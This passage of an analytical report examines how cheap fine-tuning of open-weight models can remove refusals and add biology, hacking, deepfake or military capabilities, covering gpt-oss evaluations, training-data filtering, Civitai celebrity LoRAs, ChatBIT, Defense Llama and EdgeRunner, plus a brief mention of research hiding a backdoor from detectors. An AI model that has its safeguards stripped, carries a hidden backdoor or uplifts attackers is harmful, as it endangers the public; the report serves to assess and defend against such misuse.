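The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published procedures. The difference was statistically clear only on unpublished procedures, where the original gpt-oss already led. In four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

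Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models and gave most of them no browser, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably is, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that releasing it would add little to what was already available.

#### Cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and college level. In these exercises, a contestant finds and exploits a weakness in a program to recover a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and added five simulated networks, four of them easy, in which an attacker must carry out a sequence of steps. In these tests, they compared the model only with o3.

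Fine-tuning made very little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the model card lists it as 3 percentage points below o3's. None of the models solved any of the simulated networks without help.

Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The browser hardly helped either, as the model did not try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found useful information with it in only 4 per cent. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks of this kind, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not correct these problems.

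Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, and letting it choose the best of several next moves. Neither added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of public software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

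#### How far to trust the result

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI was testing its own product and had a reason to want this answer. It did show the method to outside reviewers: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. The paper also discloses several weaknesses. The datasets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. A more skilled attacker might get better results, so the scores are a lower limit on what fine-tuning could achieve with gpt-oss.

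Still, lack of effort probably doesn't explain the failure in cybersecurity. OpenAI's engineers used their best training methods, and the model's main problem was a general weakness at long tasks, which someone with less money would find even harder to fix.

### What has changed since gpt-oss

The finding that open-weight models were poor at hacking is out of date. CAISI later compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Chinese open-weight model. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5 per cent and Kimi K2 scored 40. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 per cent and Kimi K2 scored 50.5.

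*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of longer attacks. Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than the open-weight models the company had tested before. Kimi K3 kept track of an attack over a long session, recovered from failed approaches and more often turned a partial finding into a confirmed result.

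In the American and British evaluation, Kimi K3 also reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was wider on writing exploits, where Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a group of 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, whereas the best models did so in about 20 (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

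These tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But gpt-oss had failed on all five simulated networks, most of them easy, even after expensive fine-tuning. Within a year, a free model was getting halfway through a network that seemed harder. For someone who wanted a hacking model in August 2025, waiting a year for a better base model would probably have achieved more than spending a million dollars on fine-tuning.

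### Adding knowledge that the developer left out

If a developer removes a dangerous subject from the pre-training data, the model should have no hidden ability in that subject for a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to uncover. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea with language models, and others have tested it with models of DNA, with conflicting results.

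#### A language model that never read about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the full dataset. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total. A milder version used a second program to keep some harmless biology documents in the later part of the training data. Filtering increased the computation needed by less than 1 per cent.

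They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that experts consider related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Models can often guess the right answer from its length or wording, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

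The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. Two passes through the documents came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after this training, which was more than ten times as much as the earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on their knowledge of biological threats, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

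The attack took 34 chip-hours, or roughly $100 at the H100 price (an H200 costs somewhat more). O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could manage 100 steps could easily pay for thousands more, but they expect the data to be the real obstacle. The documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. The researchers suggest that a good collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, though this estimate is loose because nobody yet knows how much a dataset's quality affects an attack like this. If they are right, the data would cost far more than the training, as in the previous section.

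Filtering the training data did not stop the models from using information supplied with a question. One test used 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models received each summary along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the text they were given. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. This danger is easy to exaggerate, because a person who can find the right document may not need a model to repeat its contents. A model that can search through thousands of papers is more worrying.

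Filtering training data also seems to protect against fine-tuning only when it removes knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained without toxic or harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They tentatively suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime.

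The models tested were small and were trained on far less data than a leading model. The questions tested recall of facts, not the ability to make anything. Filtering may work less well in a stronger model, which can infer more of the missing information from related material.

#### Virus data and Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Given the start of a sequence, it predicts the next letter. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data so that the model would be of little use to someone designing a human virus.

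Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the version with 7 billion weights. They measured it partly by perplexity, which turns the prediction error described earlier into a more intuitive number:

perplexity = 2^(average error in bits per letter)

DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has an error of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

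The team fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses and tested it on the missing one. Within 50 steps, it predicted the unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $2. Leaving out data on a few dangerous species therefore offers little protection if data on their relatives is public.

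The effect weakened with evolutionary distance. In one family of viruses, the team left a whole genus, the level above species, out of the fine-tuning data. After 1,000 steps, perplexity on the missing genus had fallen by about 20 per cent but was still higher than for harmless DNA. In another family, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Being able to predict a sequence also doesn't mean a model can design a virus. A more practical test had the model rank mutations by how well the altered virus worked, and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. The average correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 fine-tuning steps, which took 28.9 chip-hours and cost about $85. That is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. But neither model was good at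 the task, since a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

Wei and colleagues then tried to get the same information without fine-tuning Evo 2. They fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity and obtained a correlation of 0.159. They take this as a sign that the model had learned something about these viruses from the rest of its DNA data, which is plausible. But the same method reached about two thirds of that correlation on a Llama language model that had no training on DNA, so much of the signal may come from the method rather than from knowledge of viruses.

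They also say that Evo 2's abilities remain limited and are not easy to exploit, and they tested no other filtered model.

Fine-tuning quickly restored Evo 2's missing capability, while O'Brien's language models resisted it, probably because different material had been left out of their training data. Related viruses share much of their genetic code, so training on one teaches a model about another. Public databases also hold millions of viral sequences, so an attacker doesn't have to pay experts to write training data. Facts about biological threats are less related to one another and expensive to collect. Evo 2's test was also easier, since it required predicting the next letter of a familiar kind of sequence rather than answering an expert's question.

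Evidence from gpt-oss suggests that removing only some of the hazardous and biological text from a model's training data does little to limit its ability in biology. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been reduced in this way. After both models were trained in the same way to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well in biology.

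#### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A leading developer applied the idea to hacking in October 2026. Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

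| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it could still do about four fifths of the tasks. They also removed far less capability than the rest of the new training had added since Kimi K3. The effect is weak compared with that achieved by O'Brien and colleagues, who reduced their models to chance on the hardest questions.

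This is probably because exploiting a flaw is mostly programming. The attacker has to read code, work out what it does, write more code and test it. Moonshot wanted its model to excel at all of this, and on a general test of coding agents the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. A developer can remove articles about attacks from the training data, but it can't remove the model's ability to understand software without spoiling the product.

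The 81 per cent figure is also for the model before anyone tries to restore what Moonshot removed. Fine-tuning on publicly available hacking exercises might recover some of the missing 9.5 points, but the experience with gpt-oss suggests it would add little more. An attacker may not bother, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is also open and did better on Moonshot's test.

### Mass misuse: deepfakes

The clearest large-scale harm from cheap fine-tuning involves image models and requires none of the skills that OpenAI tested. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examines altered versions of image models that generate pictures of a particular real person. Its data come from Civitai, a website where people share image models.

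By December 2024 the site hosted 34,439 versions that their creators had labelled "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four fifths were labelled as made with LoRA. Some popular versions used about 200 pictures of the person, but many creators said they had needed as few as 20. One online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a home computer can have. The picture counts and training time come from creators and tutorials, not from the researchers' own trials, but the number of versions suggests that the work is easy.

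Hawkins and colleagues also examined about 15,000 versions of two popular families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They judged about 2,000 to be deepfake models, based on their names and descriptions. Ninety-six per cent of these targeted women, and the team found no mention of consent from the people depicted. Some of the people under the "Celebrity" label on Civitai were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

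The number of these models made for sexual images is uncertain. Creators had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" versions as "sexy" and far fewer as "nude", but Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to hide that purpose. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. They also counted only public models, which leaves out any that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

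About 2,800 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" versions. Half of them had shared only one version, and one account had shared 975.

A deepfake version does contain new knowledge of what one person looks like. This takes so little data because the base model can already draw skin, hair, light and bodies convincingly, and lacks only the face. The quality of the base model seems to matter as well. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, which produced better pictures than earlier open models and was easier to customise. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the increase, but by December, 44 per cent of the new LoRA versions of Flux on Civitai were deepfake models.

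The study also gives a rare count of what people do with the same base model. In the sample, 29 per cent of the Flux versions were deepfake models, compared with 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion versions. Knowing that a version came from Flux would be some evidence that it was a deepfake model, but guessing so would still be wrong in most cases.

### The base model as a rough ceiling

An outsider who knows the base model can estimate how capable a cheap fine-tuning run could make it. The estimate is more reliable if it starts from a version that doesn't refuse and has a browser and any other tools the task needs. Refusals can make the released model's published scores misleadingly low, as with gpt-oss's score of zero on the long biology questions. In cybersecurity, where gpt-oss did not refuse, even expensive fine-tuning barely changed its performance.

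How much fine-tuning can add depends on the task. Recognising a missile site or drawing a particular face needs one new piece of knowledge on top of the base model's general abilities, and a small dataset can supply it. Attacking a network takes dozens of decisions in a row, and a model that loses track after ten decisions will not learn to manage thirty from a few hundred exercises. For specialised facts, the main limit is whether someone can get the data.

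The ceiling is approximate, partly because every test of it depends on the skill of the people who did the fine-tuning. It also holds only for small budgets. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and the score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent. But Moonshot is a leading developer, and Constantin describes this as "much more training", so the gain is weak evidence of what a small group could do starting from Kimi K3.

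Even a rough ceiling can help inspectors judge what a model can do separately from what its owner intends. If they found a folder of hacking exercises next to a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss, they would have reason to suspect the owner's intentions but little reason to fear that the model could attack a network by itself. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro with no sign of fine-tuning would give them more reason to worry about the model's abilities, but no evidence that the owner meant harm.

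## Military models built on civilian ones

Chinese journals and patents, American technical papers and company announcements describe at least a dozen military models built, or planned, from civilian ones. Nearly all the details come from the developers, who had reasons to present their work well. The scores they report therefore need closer scrutiny than the press usually gives them.

### ChatBIT

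The best-known case is ChatBIT, the chatbot whose 100,000 dialogues were the example in the cost estimates above. It answers questions on military subjects and is meant for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news reports and websites. Its six developers included staff of two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. Beijing's municipal science foundation gave the project a grant.

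In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that general language models invent too many facts for intelligence work. They collected dialogues online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites their paper in a passage on LoRA, a fine-tuning method, so they may have used it. Cheung is a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington.

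Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had made from the same Meta model. They used two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared phrases of a few words | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared single words | 3.21 |
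| ROUGE-2 | Shared pairs of words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest run of words in the same order, allowing gaps | 1.59 |

Both measures usually run from 0 to 100, so these gains are small. The measures are also a poor test of whether a model invents facts. If the reference answer is "The frigate carries 16 missiles", the answer "The frigate carries 60 missiles" shares four of its five words but would mislead a commander. Training on military dialogues could raise the scores just by teaching the model the usual wording of such answers. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers consider Llama's Chinese-language training data too limited, so part of the gain may come from better Chinese.

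Cheung describes two examples from ChatBIT's developers. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. In the other, it gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure for evaluating weapons. An analyst could look up this kind of information.

The claim that ChatBIT was about 90 per cent as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, which is how many readers learned of the model, misapplied a figure for Vicuna. Cheung wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed Vicuna, which had "allegedly" reached roughly 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report from the same day, said more vaguely that ChatBIT beat some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* later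 applied the figure to ChatBIT itself in its headline. ChatBIT led Vicuna by only two or three points on a measure of shared words, which cannot support any comparison with GPT-4.

Reports also disagree about the base model, even though the developers, Zhang and colleagues, named it in a public abstract. They call it LLaMA-13B, which points to Meta's first LLaMA. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Cheung similarly links the model to Llama 2 while citing the paper on the first LLaMA. In July 2025, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) still named Llama 2. The first LLaMA is much more likely, since the developers name it and their comparison model was also built on it.

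Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training, and Meta had an interest in playing down the case. Pineau also asked what new capability the developers had really achieved, which can't be determined from their scores.

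The paper appeared in June 2024, and Reuters and Jamestown reported on it on 1 November. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The developers wrote that they would explore uses in strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions, which are much more ambitious than answering questions about public documents.

### Llama 2 and radar jamming

A second Chinese study is closer to a weapons application. Researchers linked to the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of an aircraft jamming enemy radar to defend itself. According to Cheung, the language model chose the general jamming settings, and a separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, made quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. The combination raised the program's reward by about 25 to 31 per cent.

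The reward is the score that a simulation's designers assign to good and bad moves, so a 25 per cent rise doesn't mean that a quarter more aircraft would survive. How well the result carries over to a real radar depends on how accurately the simulation models it.

Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* appears to cover the same study. Chen names the institutions as AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, and reports that the system also outperformed experienced human experts in tests. Chen calls the study the first publicly disclosed research to apply large language models directly to weapons.

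It is not clear that the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2. Cheung cites their paper for a form of training on preference data, and an illustration in the article refers to training and debugging Llama 2, which suggests that they did. But the paper's title is about using a language model to improve the training of a jamming strategy, and an ordinary copy of Llama 2 could do that by suggesting settings while only the smaller program learned. The Chengdu institute has worked this way elsewhere. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues directed simulated swarms using general GPT and DeepSeek models with carefully written prompts. The AVIC study is therefore good evidence that weapons designers experiment with civilian language models, but weak evidence about fine-tuning.

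### Chinese patents and products

ChatBIT was not the only such project. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work. The report draws on a search of Chinese military papers, patent applications, procurement records and company websites.

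The most detailed plan is a patent from a research institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker. It starts from ChatGLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The inventors propose to gather material from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical studies of weapons, then sort it into nine datasets. They would use these to make two more datasets. Military specialists would check the first and use it to fine-tune the model. The second would hold the latest intelligence, which the system would look up and add to each question.

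The second dataset is there because fine-tuning is a poor way to keep a model up to date. A model fine-tuned last month on an enemy brigade's position will still give that position, without any sign of uncertainty, after the brigade has moved. Much of the system's value would come from fresh intelligence and the people who check it, both of which are expensive.

Other patent applications in Haver's report use a wide mix of base models:

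- The Academy of Military Science institute where one of ChatBIT's developers worked proposed fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application mentions Llama, ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project.
- The academy's War Research Institute wanted to turn online reports of political and economic events into structured data. Its application discusses using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface for fine-tuning, although GPT-3.5 is a closed model.
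- DataExa, a company that counts PLA commands among its customers, sells a "military large model". A company video shows ChatGLM running its intelligence chatbot, and a later patent application starts from Qwen.

A patent shows that someone thought an idea was worth protecting, but it can mention a model that nobody ever used. Haver does not vouch for the technical claims and warns that developers and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. There is less evidence of actual customers. TRS, a company that rebuilt its main model on DeepSeek, says it has supplied an intelligence version to several defence departments and two PLA universities.

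DeepSeek's appearance there is part of a wider move to Chinese base models. Reuters (2025) described a planning system at Xi'an Technological University that also runs on DeepSeek. Its developers say it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is hard to believe because the human planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break.

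### Training on the outputs of American models

A military laboratory can't download the weights of a closed American model, but it can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the technique. Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

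In the clearest example, researchers in a PLA unit wanted a model that could summarise what a piece of computer code does. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they trained a Chinese model on summaries written by GPT-3.5. The resulting model could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reports that the smaller models did almost as well as GPT-3.5. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision.

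Baptista writes that they used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code". Sending secret code to an American company would have defeated the purpose of the project, so they probably had GPT-3.5 summarise ordinary code and kept the secret code for the finished model.

The two accounts also describe the unit differently. Baptista identifies it as Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung gives no number but says it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and notes that the Rocket Force's unit numbers begin with 96. The accounts almost certainly concern the same paper, and both descriptions could be right, since a missile force can have its own intelligence and cyber unit. But they give quite different impressions of what the model was for, even though both describe its task as summarising code.

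Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that sorts text into categories. They proposed using the program to monitor social media and moderate content. Censors, police forces and any company that runs a website could use it for these purposes.

Three of the references in Cheung's article seem to be in the wrong places. The one for this classifier leads to a paper on attacks against AI models in military command systems. The one for a claim about removing watermarks, the hidden marks that can reveal where a text or model came from, leads to a paper on sorting text with limited hardware, though that paper's title fits the classifier. The paper on watermarks is cited where the one on command systems belongs. A reader who trusted the printed reference would conclude that Claude's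 outputs had been used in research on military command, a more alarming use than a text classifier.

Another of Cheung's references doesn't support the claim that one group explicitly set out to conceal a model's origins. The paper is about planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in a model that several parties train together, and keeping detectors from finding it. Hiding a backdoor is different from hiding which model served as the teacher.

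The total of more than 80 is better evidence of how common distillation is in Chinese military research than of how often the PLA learns from OpenAI or Anthropic, because many of these projects did not need an American model. Some used distillation for ordinary compression. Reuters mentions a PLA university that shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and a team at the Academy of Military Science that shrank a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Cheung says most of the distillation research for police and public security seems to use Chinese teacher models.

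Cheung argues more broadly that Chinese military scientists are systematically copying the step-by-step reasoning of Western models, which is expensive to develop. In one study that fits this argument well, researchers at Xidian University and a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained their own model on the result. The two most detailed cases, a code summariser and a text classifier, are much more modest.

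These papers are also old by AI standards. Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military journals take one to two years to publish, so the experiments used the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Cheung reasonably calls the experiments a floor for Chinese capabilities. But copying from American models may not have grown since then, because Chinese models have improved a great deal and a military laboratory could now use one as the teacher without an account at a foreign company.

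China has rejected American accusations over distillation, accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies do similar things. Moonshot denied that it had used distillation to build Kimi K3. The PLA, China's foreign ministry and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the military papers. Anthropic replied that it doesn't sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards. Chinese military researchers worry about distillation too, and in January 2026 a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop others from copying a model through its public outputs.

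### American military models

American projects are more open about their methods, and one of them allows a fairly direct check on what fine-tuning added.

#### The US Army's TRACLM

Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe three models they made at an Army research centre. During a large exercise in 2022, their team had used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks, but the model handled military jargon poorly. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, totalling over 80 million tokens, and began fine-tuning.

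Each version of the resulting model, TRACLM, had a different base. The first started from RedPajama, an open model with 3 billion weights, the second from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and the third from a model of the same size by the French company Mistral AI. For the third version, the team used a larger Mistral model, Mixtral, to turn the Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, then mixed in about 300,000 general ones. The final training run took 26 hours on four A100 chips, or 104 chip-hours. At the rental price used earlier for the newer H100, that is about $300. Generating the questions and answers brought the total to about 72 hours, which would cost under $900 if all the work ran on the same four chips.

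The team tested its models on 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and the Army's staff college. It also used larger sets of exercises made from military texts, such as deciding whether one sentence correctly follows another. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Trained on Army documents | Army exam questions | Next-sentence exercise | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
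| TRACLM, second version (Llama 2) | Yes | 57.7 | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No | 60.8 | 75.1 | 52.0 |
| TRACLM, third version (Mistral 7B) | Yes | 69.9 | 85.6 | 61.3 |
| Mixtral, the teacher | No | 70.3 | 57.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 72.9 | 59.5 | 66.6 |

The third version beat Mistral's own chat model, made from the same base, by 9 points on the exam questions. It also led by 9 points on a general knowledge test with no particular connection to the Army, so much of the improvement may come from better all-round training in answering questions. Its 10-point lead on the next-sentence exercise could be because it had already seen some of the passages, since Ruiz and Sell used Army doctrine both for training and as a source of test material.

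Newer civilian models quickly caught up with TRACLM. Mistral's chat model did slightly better on the Army's exams than TRACLM's second version, and Llama 3, a civilian model of about the same size as the third version, did slightly better than that version. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Still, an officer who only wanted to pass the exam would have done at least as well by waiting for the next free model. The comparison between gpt-oss and Kimi K3 in hacking shows a similar pattern.

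Fine-tuning did help with vocabulary. Ruiz and Sell asked a general chatbot and TRACLM about supplying a brigade with "Class III" and "Class V". The chatbot explained these as consumables and repair parts, while TRACLM correctly answered fuel and ammunition. Getting such terms right may matter more for summarising Army reports than a few points on a test.

#### Defense Llama

Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, spent about a year fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 for military and intelligence users. The main problem was the model's refusals. Scale AI presented the result, Defense Llama, on 4 November 2024, three days after the reports on ChatBIT. Meta announced the same day that it was making its models available for American defence work.

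According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), general models kept refusing questions about war planning, even on secure networks with approved users. Dan Tadross, who led the work, said an officer who is told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop shut. Scale AI trained Defense Llama on examples and then on human feedback, partly to replace its chatty tone with the style that intelligence agencies require.

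Scale AI's *Defense Llama* says that the training data includes military doctrine and international humanitarian law. It calls the data "vast" and DefenseScoop calls it "sprawling", but neither gives a size. Tadross gave a demonstration instead of test scores. When asked which munition would destroy a hardened building with the least harm to a civilian site nearby, Defense Llama listed factors to consider, such as the hardness of the target and its distance from the civilian site. Another commercial model refused to answer. It also refused to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which Defense Llama covered in several paragraphs.

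The demonstration shows that Scale AI removed refusals, but it is weak evidence of military expertise, since a general model that didn't refuse could probably list the same factors. Military users had access to the model on some classified networks by then, but Tadross would not say which units or networks.

#### EdgeRunner

The most ambitious claim comes from EdgeRunner AI, an American company whose models run on soldiers' own computers and have to work when the network is down or off limits. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and report in *EdgeRunner 20B* that the resulting model equals GPT-5 on military tasks.

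The team started with military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about it, and a third checked them, fixing small faults and discarding bad pairs. This produced 1.6 million records. They then did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to find good settings.

The training was probably cheap. If a record averages 200 tokens, the ten passes for the final model come to 3.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,100 by the earlier rule of thumb. Most of the other runs made a single pass, so all 40 runs would cost roughly $10,000. This estimate is on the high side because gpt-oss-20b uses only some of its weights for each token, but it leaves out the computing needed to write the records and the salaries of the paper's 20 authors, which were surely much higher.

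The team wrote four military tests and compared the two models at three settings for how long they reason before answering. "Tie" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Test | Questions | How the team made it | Short reasoning | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and other combat arms | 180 | With AI, checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medicine | 446 | With AI, checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
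| Cyber operations | 142 | By a former Army expert, without AI | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | With AI, checked by Army officers | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

EdgeRunner won three of the twelve comparisons and lost two. The seven ties are weak evidence that the models are equally good, because three of the tests are small. On the cyber test at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but the result counts as a tie because the margin of error is larger than the difference.

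All three wins came on tests that the team wrote with the same AI system that had produced the training records. FitzGerald and colleagues changed the instructions and removed questions that closely matched the training data. Even so, EdgeRunner had been trained on similar questions, unlike GPT-5. EdgeRunner had no advantage on the one test that a person wrote from scratch. A language model graded the answers. The company keeps the tests secret for national security reasons, although American military staff and civil servants can ask to audit them.

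The paper gives no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much the 1.6 million records added. The experiments show that fine-tuning can hurt performance. In runs that differed only in learning rate, the lower rate led to 13 per cent more errors on the 5,000-question test than the final model made, and one ten times higher led to 128 per cent more. With the final settings, the model kept nearly all its general abilities.

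The practical advantage of EdgeRunner's model over GPT-5 is that it can run offline on an ordinary laptop, and has little to do with better performance. Its base model, gpt-oss-20b, could already do this when OpenAI released it.

EdgeRunner has since also fine-tuned a Mistral AI model, according to *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). Developers of military models seem to choose whichever base model is good, available and the right size. A US Army centre has used a French model and PLA researchers have used an American one, so the base model's country of origin is a poor indicator of which country's armed forces a military model serves.

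### What the scores leave out

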